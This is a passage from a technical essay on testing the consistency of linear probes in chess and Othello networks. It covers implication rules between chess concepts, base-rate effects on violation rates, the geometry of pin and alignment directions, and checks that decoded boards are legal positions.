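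By definition, a rook fork requires an unpinned rook that attacks two pieces worth more than a rook, which can only be queens or the king. There is only one king, so at least one of the two is a queen. If the opponent has the fork, their own king can't be in check, because it is the other side's turn, so their rook could legally take the queen if they moved next. The side to move would need two enemy queens for the same fork, because the enemy king can't be under attack on their turn. This may be why the Maia-2 list has only the opponent's version.

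Other plausible rules have exceptions. One such rule is that "White has a pinned queen" implies "Black can capture a queen", since a piece that pins a queen to its king also attacks the queen. Suppose White has a king on e1, a queen on e4 and a rook on a8, Black has a rook on e8 and a king on g8, and all other squares are empty. The black rook pins the queen, but the white rook pins the black rook along the eighth rank, so Black can't legally take the queen. The Maia-2 definition requires a legal capture, so this position breaks the rule even if both probes are right. Similarly, a side may attack an enemy piece more times than the enemy defends it and still be unable to capture it, for instance because that side is in check.

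Mistakes in a published definition can also produce false rules. The AlphaZero list defines a doubled pawn as a file with "one or more" pawns of a colour, but the usual meaning is two or more. Taken literally, the definition would make "isolated pawn" imply "doubled pawn". A researcher can catch these mistakes by checking every rule against the labels on a large sample before running any probe.

AlphaZero's concept list gives 20 implications and 28 exclusions. Maia-2's gives 80 exclusions but only one implication, mainly because 128 of its 172 concepts are about threats on particular squares. The Maia-2 probes are therefore better for testing whether outputs exclude each other than whether specific concepts imply general ones. All of these rules also hold in Chess960, so counting violations there could show whether probes contradict each other more often on unfamiliar positions.

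### Why balanced training inflates violations

Like McGrath and colleagues, Jiao and colleagues used balanced data. For each concept, they took up to 5,000 positions that contained the concept and an equal number that did not, and they measured accuracy on data balanced in the same way. Probes that average 96% accuracy on such data can still produce a very large number of false alarms on ordinary positions.

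Suppose a probe is wrong on 4% of positions that contain its concept and 4% of those that don't, and the concept occurs in 1% of ordinary positions. In 100,000 positions, the probe outputs yes on 960 of the 1,000 that contain the concept and on 3,960 of the 99,000 that don't. It outputs yes almost five times as often as the concept occurs, and about four out of five of those outputs are wrong.

In the same example, a second, more general concept occurs in 10% of positions, including all those with the first, and its probe has the same error rates. If the two probes' errors are independent within each group of positions, the conditional violation rate is 71%. With the same network and probes, the rate would have been 7% on a sample in which half the positions contained the first concept. It is lower only because false alarms make up a smaller share of the first probe's yes outputs.

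The size of the distortion follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the share of ordinary positions that contain the concept, and let p be the probability from a probe that is calibrated on balanced data. The odds on ordinary positions are then

p / (1 − p) × π / (1 − π)

These odds are greater than 1 only if p is greater than 1 − π, so the threshold for a concept that occurs in 1% of positions should be 0.99. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the probe outputs yes whenever the concept's probability given the activations is above its base rate of 1%.

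This correction assumes that the probe's probabilities are reliable near 0 and 1. The penalty on large weights tends to push the probabilities towards the middle, so some probes would rarely reach 0.99 even on clear cases. Matching the number of yes outputs to the concept's frequency, as in the pawn-check example, avoids that problem.

The correction also assumes that the negative examples are typical positions without the concept, which isn't always true. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* made its negative examples for Hex by taking boards with a pattern and moving the pattern's pieces to random places. That is a good way to test whether a probe recognises the pattern itself, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for ordinary boards. A researcher would have to measure that rate separately before counting violations.

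### Combining the rules into one score

With dozens of rules, there are two obvious ways to calculate an overall rate. Let R be the number of rules, and count the firings F and violations V for each rule as before. Then:

average over rules = (sum of V / F) / R

average over firings = (sum of V) / (sum of F)

The two averages can differ widely. Suppose the rule about protected passed pawns fires 10,000 times and is violated 100 times, while the rule about rook forks fires 50 times and is violated 20 times. The average over rules is 20.5%, and the average over firings is 1.2%. Averaging over rules shows how the probes do on a typical rule, but the result depends heavily on just 50 firings. The average over firings shows how often a yes output leads to a contradiction, but the rook forks hardly affect it.

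Two measures from work on images make opposite choices here. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, average over firings. They study image classifiers that first decide which named concepts are present and then choose a label from those concepts alone. If "school" is active, "building" should be too. Their hierarchical consistency score is

1 − (number of times a specific concept is active without its general one) / (number of times a specific concept is active)

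where both counts run over all pairs of concepts. It equals one minus the average over firings.

Grandien and colleagues average over pairs instead. One of their seven requirements for hierarchies of features is activation implication, which they test with the conditional measure they use for "tennis racket" and "tennis". They calculate it for each pair and take the mean, so a pair that is rarely active counts as much as a common one. A general feature with many specific features under it still has more influence, because it belongs to more pairs.

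The same thing would happen with the chess rules. Of the 81 Maia-2 rules, 64 come from the row about threats on the same square, so an average over rules would give that row 79% of the weight. Averaging within each row first, and then across rows, would prevent this. A researcher would also need to set a minimum number of firings in advance, because a rate based on three firings means very little.

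Exclusions raise a further problem because either concept can be the antecedent. If one probe outputs yes on 1,000 positions, the other on 50, and both on 25, the conditional rate is 2.5% with the first as antecedent and 50% with the second. Reporting both rates is clearest. A simple convention for a combined score is to use the probe that outputs yes less often as the antecedent, since a larger share of its yes outputs are contradictory.

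Chains of implications can lead to double-counting. Suppose there were also a probe for "at least two passed pawns". Passed pawns on adjacent files imply at least two passed pawns, which in turn imply a passed pawn, so the direct rule from the first concept to the last is redundant. If the first probe outputs yes and the last outputs no, the middle probe violates the second link by outputting yes or the first link by outputting no. Every violation of the direct rule is therefore already counted as a violation of exactly one link. Grandien and colleagues avoid this double-counting with transitive reduction, which removes any direct link between two features that a longer chain already connects.

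Transitive reduction doesn't remove every overlap. Four rows of the table have "passed pawn" as their consequent. If that probe misses a protected passed pawn on the seventh rank, it can violate two rules at once, although neither follows from the other. Reporting the number of positions with at least one violation next to the total would show how much of the total comes from such repeats.

An overall score also doesn't show which concepts cause the violations. A rate of 10% could come from every rule failing a tenth of the time, or from one bad probe that appears in many rules. The main result should therefore be a list of rules, each with its firings, violations, conditional rate and independent-error baseline. Comparing AlphaZero's 48 rules with their baselines at the usual 5% level would make two or three look unusual by chance, so a single unusual rule is worth checking on new games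 before trying to explain it.

### Scores that reward too many yes outputs

The more often the consequent's probe outputs yes, the better the score, even if its outputs are random. If a passed-pawn probe outputs yes on a random 40% of positions, it will agree with 40% of the yes outputs from the protected-pawn probe. A set of probes that always output yes would satisfy every implication.

Uyterlinde and colleagues control for this with sparsity-matched baselines. Their own model places concepts in a curved space in which the region for "building" should contain the region for "school". They compare it with an ordinary model whose threshold is set so that both models have the same number of active concepts on average. This prevents either model from scoring higher just by activating more concepts.

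Both models scored much lower when fewer concepts were active. On SUN397, a collection of photographs of scenes, the curved-space model scored 0.84 and the ordinary one 0.63 at the most permissive setting. At the strictest setting, with the fewest active concepts, they scored 0.17 and 0.08. Uyterlinde and colleagues emphasise that their curved-space model had its largest relative advantage at the strictest setting, where it scored about twice as high as the ordinary one. But a score of 0.17 means that the general concept was missing 83% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the model's activations as hierarchically consistent by construction.

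Matching the average number of active concepts is also insufficient, because a model could improve its score with the same total by activating general concepts more often and specific ones less often. Chess allows a stricter control because the labels show how often each concept occurs. When comparing two layers or networks, a researcher could set each probe's threshold separately so that it outputs yes equally often in both.

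Grandien and colleagues also require what they call frequent refinement, which works against general features that are always on. When a general feature is active, at least one of its specific features often should be too. They don't require this every time, because an image can show tennis without showing anything that has its own specific feature. In chess, the requirement can sometimes be exact. If the king is in check, at least one type of piece must be giving check, so the probes break a rule when the check probe outputs yes but the probes for check by each type of piece all output no. The published concepts don't provide such a rule for passed pawns, because a passed pawn can be unprotected, far from the seventh rank and without another passed pawn beside it.

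Exclusions are a simpler safeguard. Probes that always output yes would satisfy all 20 AlphaZero implications but violate all 28 exclusions on every position. Probes that always output no would still satisfy every exclusion, so how often the probes fire matters here too.

High activation implication can also result from a model's design. H-SAE, one of the autoencoders Grandien and colleagues tested, has a built-in hierarchy, so its general and specific features are consistently active together. But its supposedly specific features were almost never more specific than the general ones above them. In chess, the labels define what each probe should detect, so a researcher can check a consistent set of probes for this fault by measuring their accuracy on the same positions.

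## Absolute pins in a chess transformer that plays without search

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (ICML 2026), a study of absolute pins, appears to be the closest published work to a test of a chess implication. It compares a direction for pins in a network's activations with a direction for a broader concept that every pin implies, and finds that the two are nearly perpendicular. That angle is a poor guide to how often the two probes would contradict each other, though it may look like evidence that the network represents the two concepts separately.

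### The network and the pin probe

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained the network to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations. It has 270 million parameters and 16 layers, with 1,024 activations for each input symbol. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish on every legal move in every position, which gave 15.3 billion evaluations. The network receives a position and one move, and it outputs a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of the win percentage. To play, a program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest expected win percentage. Without searching through future positions, the network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs there.

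The pin study trained a linear probe to detect absolute pins from this network's activations. The probe scored well above three baselines, each of which rules out a different explanation for its performance.

The first baseline takes bitboards as input, which are grids of zeros and ones that mark where each kind of piece stands. A linear probe can't reliably detect pins from these. Suppose White has a king and knights on e4 and g4, and Black has a king on a8 and one rook. With the white king on e1 and the rook on e8, the knight on e4 is pinned. With the king on g1 and the rook on g8, the knight on g4 is pinned. There is no pin if the king is on e1 and the rook on g8, or if the king is on g1 and the rook on e8. Taken together, the two positions with a pin contain the same pieces on the same squares as the two without. A linear probe adds up one weight for each piece on its square, so its scores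 for the two pairs have the same total. It therefore can't score both positions with a pin above its threshold and both positions without one below it.

An untrained network also combines the pieces, though with random weights, and a probe might find pins in the result. The second baseline measures how well such a probe works. The third, random labels, is a control that McGrath and colleagues also used for AlphaZero. It is needed because a probe with 1,024 inputs can typically fit any labels on up to 1,025 positions. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that, in a setting with far more activations than samples, linear probes for all 148 concepts tested classified their training samples perfectly.

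The choice of layer to probe also matters. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* studied the same network, which it describes as having 18 layers. Its probes for strategic concepts reached about 80–85% accuracy at best in the early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15. Experts labelled the concepts by choosing positions that illustrate themes such as "knight outposts", so the labels don't support exact implications as the definition of an absolute pin does.

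### What happened when the study changed the activations

The pin study used mean-difference patching to test whether the network uses the information that the probe found. Researchers average the activations separately for positions with and without the concept, then subtract one average from the other. They shift a position's activations along the resulting direction and observe how the output changes.

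Patching along the pin direction changed the network's predicted values, but an equal shift along a direction for king–slider alignment had a larger effect. Alignment is the broader geometric relation between the king and a slider (a queen, rook or bishop). The effect of patching the pin direction is therefore weak evidence that the network uses pins in particular.

The network's recommended move also rarely changed, even though the output moved to a different bucket much more often. Each bucket is less than 0.8 percentage points wide, so a small change in the predicted value can change the bucket. If patching lowered the win percentage of every move by three points, it could change the bucket for all of them without changing their order.

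The probe worked best at one layer and patching had its largest effect at another, in both this network and a version with 9 million parameters, possibly because the two methods measure different things. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes a direction that separates examples with and without a feature from one that changes the feature when researchers intervene. The first is perpendicular to the probe's boundary, while the second follows how the activations change with the feature and need not be perpendicular to the boundary.

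In experiments on language models, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* found that patching can also produce the intended effect by activating a dormant pathway, using a component that normally has no causal connection to the output. The same could happen in a chess network, so a change in its output after patching might reveal little about how it evaluates ordinary positions.

### Why the pin and alignment directions could be nearly orthogonal

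An enemy slider is "aligned" with the king if they share a line of the kind that slider moves along, regardless of any pieces between them. Every absolute pin therefore implies alignment. The study reports that the directions for the two concepts are nearly orthogonal, although one might expect such closely related concepts to have similar directions.

Researchers usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. Unrelated directions are usually close to orthogonal when there are many activations. With 1,024 activations, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.03. Directions for related concepts can also be nearly orthogonal, depending on which positions researchers compare.

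Suppose a simplified network has two activations, which average (0, 0) for positions without alignment, (1, 0) for aligned positions without a pin, and (1, 1) for positions with a pin. If 10% of aligned positions contain a pin, the average for all aligned positions is (1, 0.1), so the alignment direction is (1, 0.1).

There are two natural ways to compute the pin direction:

| Positions compared with the pins | Their average | Pin direction | Cosine with the alignment direction |
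|---|---|---|---|
| All positions without a pin, 30% of them aligned | (0.3, 0) | (0.7, 1) | 0.65 |
| Only aligned positions without a pin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.10 |

The network is the same in both rows, but the angle is 49° in the first and 84° in the second. A researcher who wanted a pin direction that captured more than alignment would have good reason to use the second comparison. That choice would produce the near-right angle, which could occur even in a network where every pin also activates alignment.

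Work on other networks has found a similar pattern. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) writes the condition for a general concept, the parent, and a specific one, the child, as

(v_child − v_parent) · v_parent = 0

This makes the added part of the child, but not the whole child, orthogonal to the parent. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) measured both angles for pairs such as "dog" and "mammal". The cosine between child and parent averaged about 0.72, while the cosine between the added part and the parent was close to 0. The simplified chess network has almost the same geometry, since the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, 0) is 0.71.

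A network without a special mechanism for hierarchies could also show this pattern. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found approximately the same orthogonality in a model built only from how often words occur together. Alignments and pins also occur together in regular ways in chess, so their co-occurrence could explain the pattern there.

It also matters whether researchers made the directions orthogonal themselves. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) trained probes for four concepts in a language model and then applied Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which removes from each direction the part it shares with earlier ones. The largest cosine afterwards was 0.069, and the paper concludes that orthogonality is a property of the model. But the procedure is designed to produce orthogonal directions, so the result can't support that conclusion.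 The relevant evidence would be the angles between the directions before the procedure.

The meaning of the pin result depends on whether its directions come from probe weights, differences between averages, or vectors made orthogonal afterwards. The directions alone would not give the violation rate, which also depends on the thresholds and on the network's activations on real positions.

### When one probe's yes region lies inside another's

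The earlier claim that two linear probes can satisfy an implication everywhere only if their boundaries are parallel has a short proof, which also gives the condition on the thresholds. Let A be the antecedent's probe and C the consequent's. Each outputs yes when its score is positive:

score of A = w_A · h + b_A

score of C = w_C · h + b_C

Assume that neither list of weights is all zeros. Every activation to which A responds yes also gets a yes from C if and only if there is a positive number λ such that

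w_C = λ w_A and b_C ≥ λ b_A

The "if" half follows by substitution. When both conditions hold,

score of C = λ × (score of A) + (b_C − λ b_A)

The last bracket is zero or more, so C's score is positive whenever A's is.

For the other half, there are three ways in which the conditions can fail:

- If the weights are not parallel, start from any activation on which A outputs yes. Some direction is perpendicular to w_A but not to w_C. Moving along it leaves A's score unchanged, and moving far enough one way makes C's score negative.
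- If the weights point in opposite directions, moving along w_A raises A's score and lowers C's. Far enough along, A outputs yes and C outputs no.
- If the weights point the same way but b_C is less than λ b_A, the bracket is negative. Choose an activation where A's score is positive but very close to zero. C's score there is negative.

Each case contains a violation, which completes the proof. The equivalent result for regions that include their boundaries appears in University of Waterloo notes on a mathematics assignment.

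The result is the same whether the angle between the probes is 5° or 90°. If activations were spread evenly in every direction around a point where the boundaries cross, the conditional violation rate would be the angle divided by 180°, or about 3% for 5° and 50% for 90°. Activations from real positions are far more structured, so the actual rates can be very different.

### An example with orthogonal probes and no violations

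Return to the network with two activations, x and y. Let the alignment probe output yes when x is above 0.5, and the pin probe when y is above 0.5. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they are exactly orthogonal. There are four combinations:

| Activations (x, y) | Alignment probe | Pin probe | Position that produces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | No | No | No alignment |
| (1, 0) | Yes | No | Alignment without a pin |
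| (1, 1) | Yes | Yes | Absolute pin |
| (0, 1) | No | Yes | None |

If every real position produced one of the first three pairs, the probes would never violate the implication, but they would if an unusual position produced (0.4, 0.6).

Nearly parallel probes can produce many more violations. Suppose the pin probe stays the same, but the alignment probe outputs yes when 0.1x + y is above 0.5. The angle between the probes is now only about 6°. At (−3, 0.6), the pin probe outputs yes, but the alignment probe outputs no because 0.1x + y is 0.3. If most pins in some other network produced activations near that point, most of the pin probe's correct outputs would be violations.

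The table also shows that patching can produce activations that match no possible board. Adding the pin direction (0, 1) to the activations of a position without alignment gives the last row, which corresponds to a pin without alignment. Researchers could detect such cases by running the alignment probe on the patched activations.

A transformer trained on Sudoku represents concepts that have different directions but connected values. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) trained 243 probes to detect whether each digit was present in each row, column and box. In the middle layers, the probes correctly predicted a digit's status in all 27 groups at once. According to the paper, the possible digits for an empty cell are a linear function of this information.

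Let r, c and b be 1 if a digit is already in the cell's row, column or box, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The digit is excluded from the cell when r + c + b is above 0.5. The rule "in the row implies excluded" holds for every combination of zeros and ones, although the row probe uses only r and the exclusion formula uses all three. The rule would fail for r = 1, c = −1 and b = 0, but no puzzle has those values.

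### A test for pinned pieces that leave their line

The rule that a pinned piece can't leave its line is a stronger test than alignment because it connects a pin to specific moves. The following test is a proposal.

A researcher would train one pin probe for each square where a piece of the side to move can be pinned. There are 60 such squares, since the king cannot stand behind a piece in a corner. The researcher would also need a legality output for each move. Ruoss and colleagues list 1,968 possible moves, each defined by its start square, end square and any promotion, so a network that receives only the position would need a separate legality probe for each one. Their 270-million-parameter network receives the move as part of its input, so a single legality probe could be run on every move.

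In this network, the activations for the board can also depend on the input move, so the pin and legality probes should read the same run of the network. The correct pin output is the same for every input move, so the researcher could also check that the pin probe's output doesn't change with the move.

A pair of outputs is a violation if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The pin probe for the moving piece's square outputs yes.
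2. The move leaves the line through that square and the king's square.
3. The legality probe outputs yes for the move.

The conditional violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of moves that meet the first two conditions. If the piece and its king don't share a line, a positive result from the pin probe is already an error, and the researcher should count it separately.

The count should include only moves that the piece could make if it weren't pinned. For a rook on e4 pinned along the e-file, the full list contains 28 moves from e4 that leave the file, but 21 of them are bishop or knight moves. A legality probe could correctly reject those 21 and wrongly accept all seven rook moves. Its violation rate would then be 25% over all 28 moves, but 100% over the rook moves.

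The same problem affects the legality probe's training data. An average position has about 30 legal moves, so most of the 1,968 moves are illegal for obvious reasons, such as starting from an empty square. A probe trained on random illegal moves could score well without learning anything about pins. Its negative examples should include moves that follow the piece's movement rules but leave the king in check.

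As in the pawn-check example, false alarms by the antecedent's probe can dominate the result. In an invented sample of 100,000 suitable moves, pinned pieces make 2,000. The pin probe outputs yes for 95% of these and for 1% of the others. The legality probe outputs yes for 10% of the moves by pinned pieces and 98% of the rest. If the errors are independent within each group:

| Moving piece | Moves | Pin probe outputs yes | Violations |
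|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned | 2,000 | 1,900 | 190 |
| Not pinned | 98,000 | 980 | 960 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,880 | 1,150 |

The conditional rate is 40%, but 83% of the violations come from false alarms about pieces that aren't pinned. The researcher should report these separately, because only the other 17% involve pinned pieces whose illegal moves the legality probe accepted. The researcher should again group the data by game when computing error bars, especially since all the moves of one piece share a single pin.

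Some pieces and moves need special treatment:

- **Knights.** A pinned knight is the simplest case, with up to eight moves to test, all of them illegal.
- **Moves along the line.** These don't count as violations, but they are useful as a control, because a legality probe that rejected every move by a pinned piece would have no violations on real pins. The researcher should check that it accepts legal moves along the line.
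- **Pawns.** A pawn pinned along a file may advance but not capture. A pawn pinned along a rank can't move at all.
- **En passant by a pinned pawn.** The landing square determines whether the pawn leaves the line. With a white king on g3, a white pawn on e5 and a black bishop on c7, the pawn is pinned along the diagonal. If Black has just played a pawn from d7 to d5, White may capture it en passant because the white pawn lands on d6, which is on the same diagonal.
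- **En passant without a pin.** Suppose White has a king on a5 and a pawn on e5, Black has a rook on h5, and a black pawn has just moved from d7 to d5. If the rank is otherwise empty, the en passant capture removes both pawns from it and exposes the king. The capture is illegal, although neither pawn was pinned beforehand.

The rule from pins to illegal moves still holds in the last case, but its converse fails. A researcher can't assume that an unpinned piece's move is legal just because it follows the piece's movement rules and the king is not in check. Chess software has to allow for this too. Code on Docs.rs, a documentation site for the programming language Rust, runs an additional check on its list of moves if a piece blocks an enemy slider's line to the king or if en passant is possible.

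### The network never trained on illegal moves

The legality half of this test has a serious problem in the 270-million-parameter network. Stockfish evaluated only legal moves, so the training data contained no illegal ones, and training never corrected the network's outputs for them.

Ruoss and colleagues let such a network choose from all moves, including illegal ones. They used 1,000 positions from each of three sources and also tested a version they had trained to predict Stockfish's best move. The table shows how often each type of network chose a legal move.

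| Training target | Opening positions | Puzzles | Test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a given move | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Best move | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

The first type of network could still have information about pins despite the low scores. In normal play, a separate program supplies the legal moves, so the network never has to reject an illegal one. But the low scores make a violation hard to interpret. If the pin probe correctly outputs yes and the legality probe wrongly classifies a move off the pin line as legal, the network may not have needed to represent whether its input move is legal. A good legality score would also be ambiguous, because the probe might detect that a combination of position and move is unlike the training data.

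The version trained to predict the best move is a better subject. It assigns probabilities to all 1,968 moves, and training raises the probability of Stockfish's choice and lowers the rest. Illegal moves are never the correct answer, so training gives the network an indirect signal about legality. The network also receives only the position, so the pin probes and all the legality probes can read the same activations.

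For the value-predicting network, a researcher could test the opponent's legal replies instead. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a rook on e4, and Black has a king on g8, a rook on e8 and a queen on d7. If Black plays the queen to a4, the white rook attacks it but can't legally capture it, because the rook is pinned along the e-file. Without the pin, Black would lose the queen, so an accurate evaluation of the move depends on the pin. The researcher could train one probe for "the white rook is pinned" and another for "the opponent can legally capture the piece that just moved". If the rook is the only piece attacking the queen, positive results from both probes would contradict the rules of chess. Every input in this test is a legal move, like those in the network's training data.

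## Whether board probes describe one possible position

To test whether a network that receives only moves has reconstructed the board, researchers usually train a separate probe for each of the 64 squares. Together, the 64 outputs describe a whole board, which is jointly valid if the rules of chess allow it. High accuracy on single squares doesn't guarantee joint validity, because one wrong square can make a board impossible.

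### Accuracy per square and per board

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes two versions of Chess-GPT, one with 8 layers and one with 16. Both were trained on 16 million human games from Lichess. They receive a game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predict the next character.

At each layer, Karvonen trained one linear probe per square. Each probe assigns probabilities to 13 labels: blank, or one of the six types of piece on either side. Karvonen labelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of white and black, so White's moves and Black's moves needed separate sets of 64 probes. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games outside the network's training data and tested them on another 10,000. The best layer of the 16-layer network reached 99.6% accuracy per square, and the best layer of the 8-layer network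 99.1%. Probes on untrained networks reached about 75%, but at least half the squares are blank in any chess position, so answering "blank" every time would score at least 50%.

The original blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), reported 99.2% accuracy. A reader pointed out that a probe could reach this figure while getting only 50% of whole positions right, and asked whether Karvonen had checked. The later paper reports accuracy per square and scores for each type of piece, which don't show how often the whole position is right.

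If errors on different squares were independent, the share of boards with all 64 squares correct would be

0.992⁶⁴ ≈ 0.60

The true share of boards with no errors could be higher or lower. At 99.2% accuracy per square, a board has 0.51 wrong squares on average. If no board had more than one, 49% of boards would be entirely correct. If the errors all fell on the same few boards, up to 99.2% could be.

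The same calculation gives a much worse result for a 12-layer chess network that Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) probed in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. Probes on the best layers classified 95% of squares correctly, which leaves about three wrong squares per board.

| Probes | Accuracy per square | Whole boards correct if errors are independent | Possible range |
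|---|---|---|---|
| Chess-GPT, blog post | 99.2% | 60% | 49–99% |
| Chess-GPT, 8 layers | 99.1% | 56% | 42–99% |
| Chess-GPT, 16 layers | 99.6% | 77% | 74–99.6% |
| Davis and colleagues | 95% | 4% | 0–95% |

Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, which would make whole-board accuracy higher than if errors were independent. But per-square accuracy alone is not enough to calculate whole-board accuracy.

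Whole-board accuracy is easy to measure directly. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks to output the complete state of the game after every move, and counted a state as correct only if all 75 labels were right. There is one label for each of the 64 squares, and the other 11 cover whose turn it is, castling rights, en passant and the move counters. Their largest networks, with about 35 to 43 million parameters, got at least 99.95% of states right on human games. On random legal games of the same lengths, they got between 96.6% and 99.0% right. On random games of their original, longer lengths, one of these networks got only 61% right.

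Unlike Chess-GPT, these networks learned from the correct board after every move, so their scores don't apply to it. But the scores show that testing only on human games can miss failures to follow the rules, so researchers should also test board probes on random legal games.

### Boards that break the rules

Whole-board accuracy requires the true position. Some wrong boards are recognisable without it because they break rules that hold in every chess game:

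- Each side has exactly one king.
- No pawn stands on the first or last rank.
- Neither side has more than eight pawns.
- Extra pieces must come from promoted pawns. For each side, count every queen beyond the first and every rook, bishop or knight beyond the second. This number plus the number of pawns can't exceed eight.
- The side that has just moved is not in check.

The last rule depends on whose turn it is, which the researcher can work out from the move list, and it applies only after a complete move. The network that Davis and colleagues trained receives a move's start and end squares as separate symbols, so half of its inputs stop in the middle of a move.

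To count impossible boards, a researcher would run all 64 probes on each held-out position, take the most probable label for each square and check the resulting board against every rule. A board that breaks three rules counts once. If I of N boards are impossible, and W of the N contain at least one wrong square, the two useful rates are

impossible-board rate = I / N

share of wrong boards that are impossible = I / W

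Only the second requires the true positions. The first also needs a baseline in which errors are independent across squares. The researcher can simulate this baseline by giving each square random errors at the rates measured for its true contents.

No published study appears to report either rate for Chess-GPT, but its probe score for the opponent's king limits how often the decoded boards can break the rule that the opponent has exactly one king. The score is 0.983 for the 16-layer network. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of real kings that the probes find with the share of their king outputs that are correct. Since every true board has exactly one such king, this means about 3.4 errors per 100 boards, if the score pools all 64 squares. Some errors may cancel out, because a king placed on the wrong square counts as two errors but still leaves the board with one king. Between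 0 and about 3.5% of the decoded boards therefore have the wrong number of opponent's kings.

High accuracy per square does very little to rule out impossible boards. Suppose a set of probes is perfect except that it labels both kings' squares as blank on every board. Every board it describes is impossible because it has no kings, yet the probes are right on 62 of 64 squares, or 96.9%, which is higher than the accuracy of the best layer in the study by Davis and colleagues.

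### Wrong boards and impossible boards

If the probes label every square correctly in the position after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 except a2, which they label as blank, the board they describe is wrong but possible. The game could have gone 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Ng1 Nb4 4.Nf3 Nxa2 5.Ng1 Nb4 6.Nf3 Nc6, with a black knight taking the pawn and returning. If instead their only error is to label the white king on e1 as a queen, the board is impossible because White has no king.

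Both boards have 63 correct squares. For the first board, the network might be tracking a coherent but wrong position. That can't explain the second board, because no game leads to it.

The rules also miss some impossible boards. One example is the starting position with White's dark-squared bishop on f4 instead of c1. Each side has a permitted number of each piece, but the bishop can't have left c1 with pawns still on b2 and d2, and it can't be a promoted piece because White still has all eight pawns. Finding every case like this would require working out whether any legal game leads to the board, so I / N is a lower limit on the true rate.

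Probes can produce an impossible board even when the network's information is consistent. Suppose the activations imply that the white king is on g1 with probability 0.40, h1 with probability 0.35 or f1 with probability 0.25. Each possibility has exactly one white king. But all three probabilities are below 0.5, so if each square would otherwise be blank, choosing the most probable label for each square gives a board without a white king.

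A researcher can test whether the probe probabilities could come from a mixture of possible boards by adding them up. The white-king probabilities over all 64 squares must sum to 1. The sum for a side's pawns must not exceed 8, and the sum for pawns on the first and last ranks must be 0. We propose reporting these sums next to the count of impossible boards. A king total of 0.3 or 1.8 can't come from uncertainty among possible boards, although it can come from poorly calibrated probes.

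If the decoder, the program that turns probe outputs into a board, enforces the rule being tested, the test measures the decoder rather than the network. For example, a decoder could place the only white king on the square with the highest white-king probability. The decoded board would then have exactly one white king even if that probability were 0.02, or if the activations came from an untrained network. Building in the rule would probably improve accuracy, and it makes sense when the aim is to recover the position.

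The design of Karvonen's probes already guarantees one rule of this kind. The 13 probabilities for a square add up to 1 and the decoder picks one label, so the decoded board can never have two pieces on the same square. Testing that rule would take a separate yes-or-no probe for each type of piece on each square.

### Different histories of the same position

A decoded board can also contradict one decoded from another game. The move sequences 1.Nc3 Nc6 2.Nb5 Nb4 and 1.Na3 Na6 2.Nb5 Nb4 lead to the same position. If the probes decode different boards from the two games, at least one board is wrong, even if both are possible positions.

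Chess positions with the same pieces on the same squares can still differ in castling rights, en passant rights, earlier repetitions and the count towards a draw under the fifty-move rule. For example, after 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Rg1 Rg8 3.Rh1 Rh8, the pieces stand where they did after 1.Nf3 Nf6, but neither side may castle kingside any more. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program that reused its network's evaluations when two move orders led to exactly the same state. Requiring these details to agree ruled out most apparent matches, and reuse saved less than 0.2% of evaluations.

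Matching the pieces is enough when testing probes that decode only the pieces, but testing the network's predicted moves requires matching everything that affects which moves are legal.

### Othello networks trained on championship and random games

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the moves predicted by two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games of random legal moves.

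"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" argues that checking only whether the next move is legal is too weak a test. Its example is an invented game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and gives every column the same probability will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full. Two different positions may also allow the same next moves, with the legal moves differing only many moves later.

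Vafa and colleagues therefore compared long continuations. They simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that at least two games had reached. For each pair of games with the same board, they gave the network the first game's moves up to that board and sampled 30 continuations to the end of the game, using only moves with a probability above 1%. The pair scored 1 if every move in these continuations also had a probability above 1% when the network was given the second game's moves instead, and 0 otherwise.

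The average score was 0.98 for the network trained on synthetic games and 0.00 for the one trained on championship games. An untrained network also scored 0.00.

The networks also differed in how well they distinguished different boards. For pairs of boards, Vafa and colleagues looked for continuations that were legal from one board but not the other. The championship network distinguished the two boards on 27% of these continuations, and the synthetic network did so on nearly all of them.

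Another test replaced some of each network's moves with random legal ones. The table shows how many of the resulting games stayed legal throughout.

| Chance of replacing each move | Trained on championship games | Trained on synthetic games |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |

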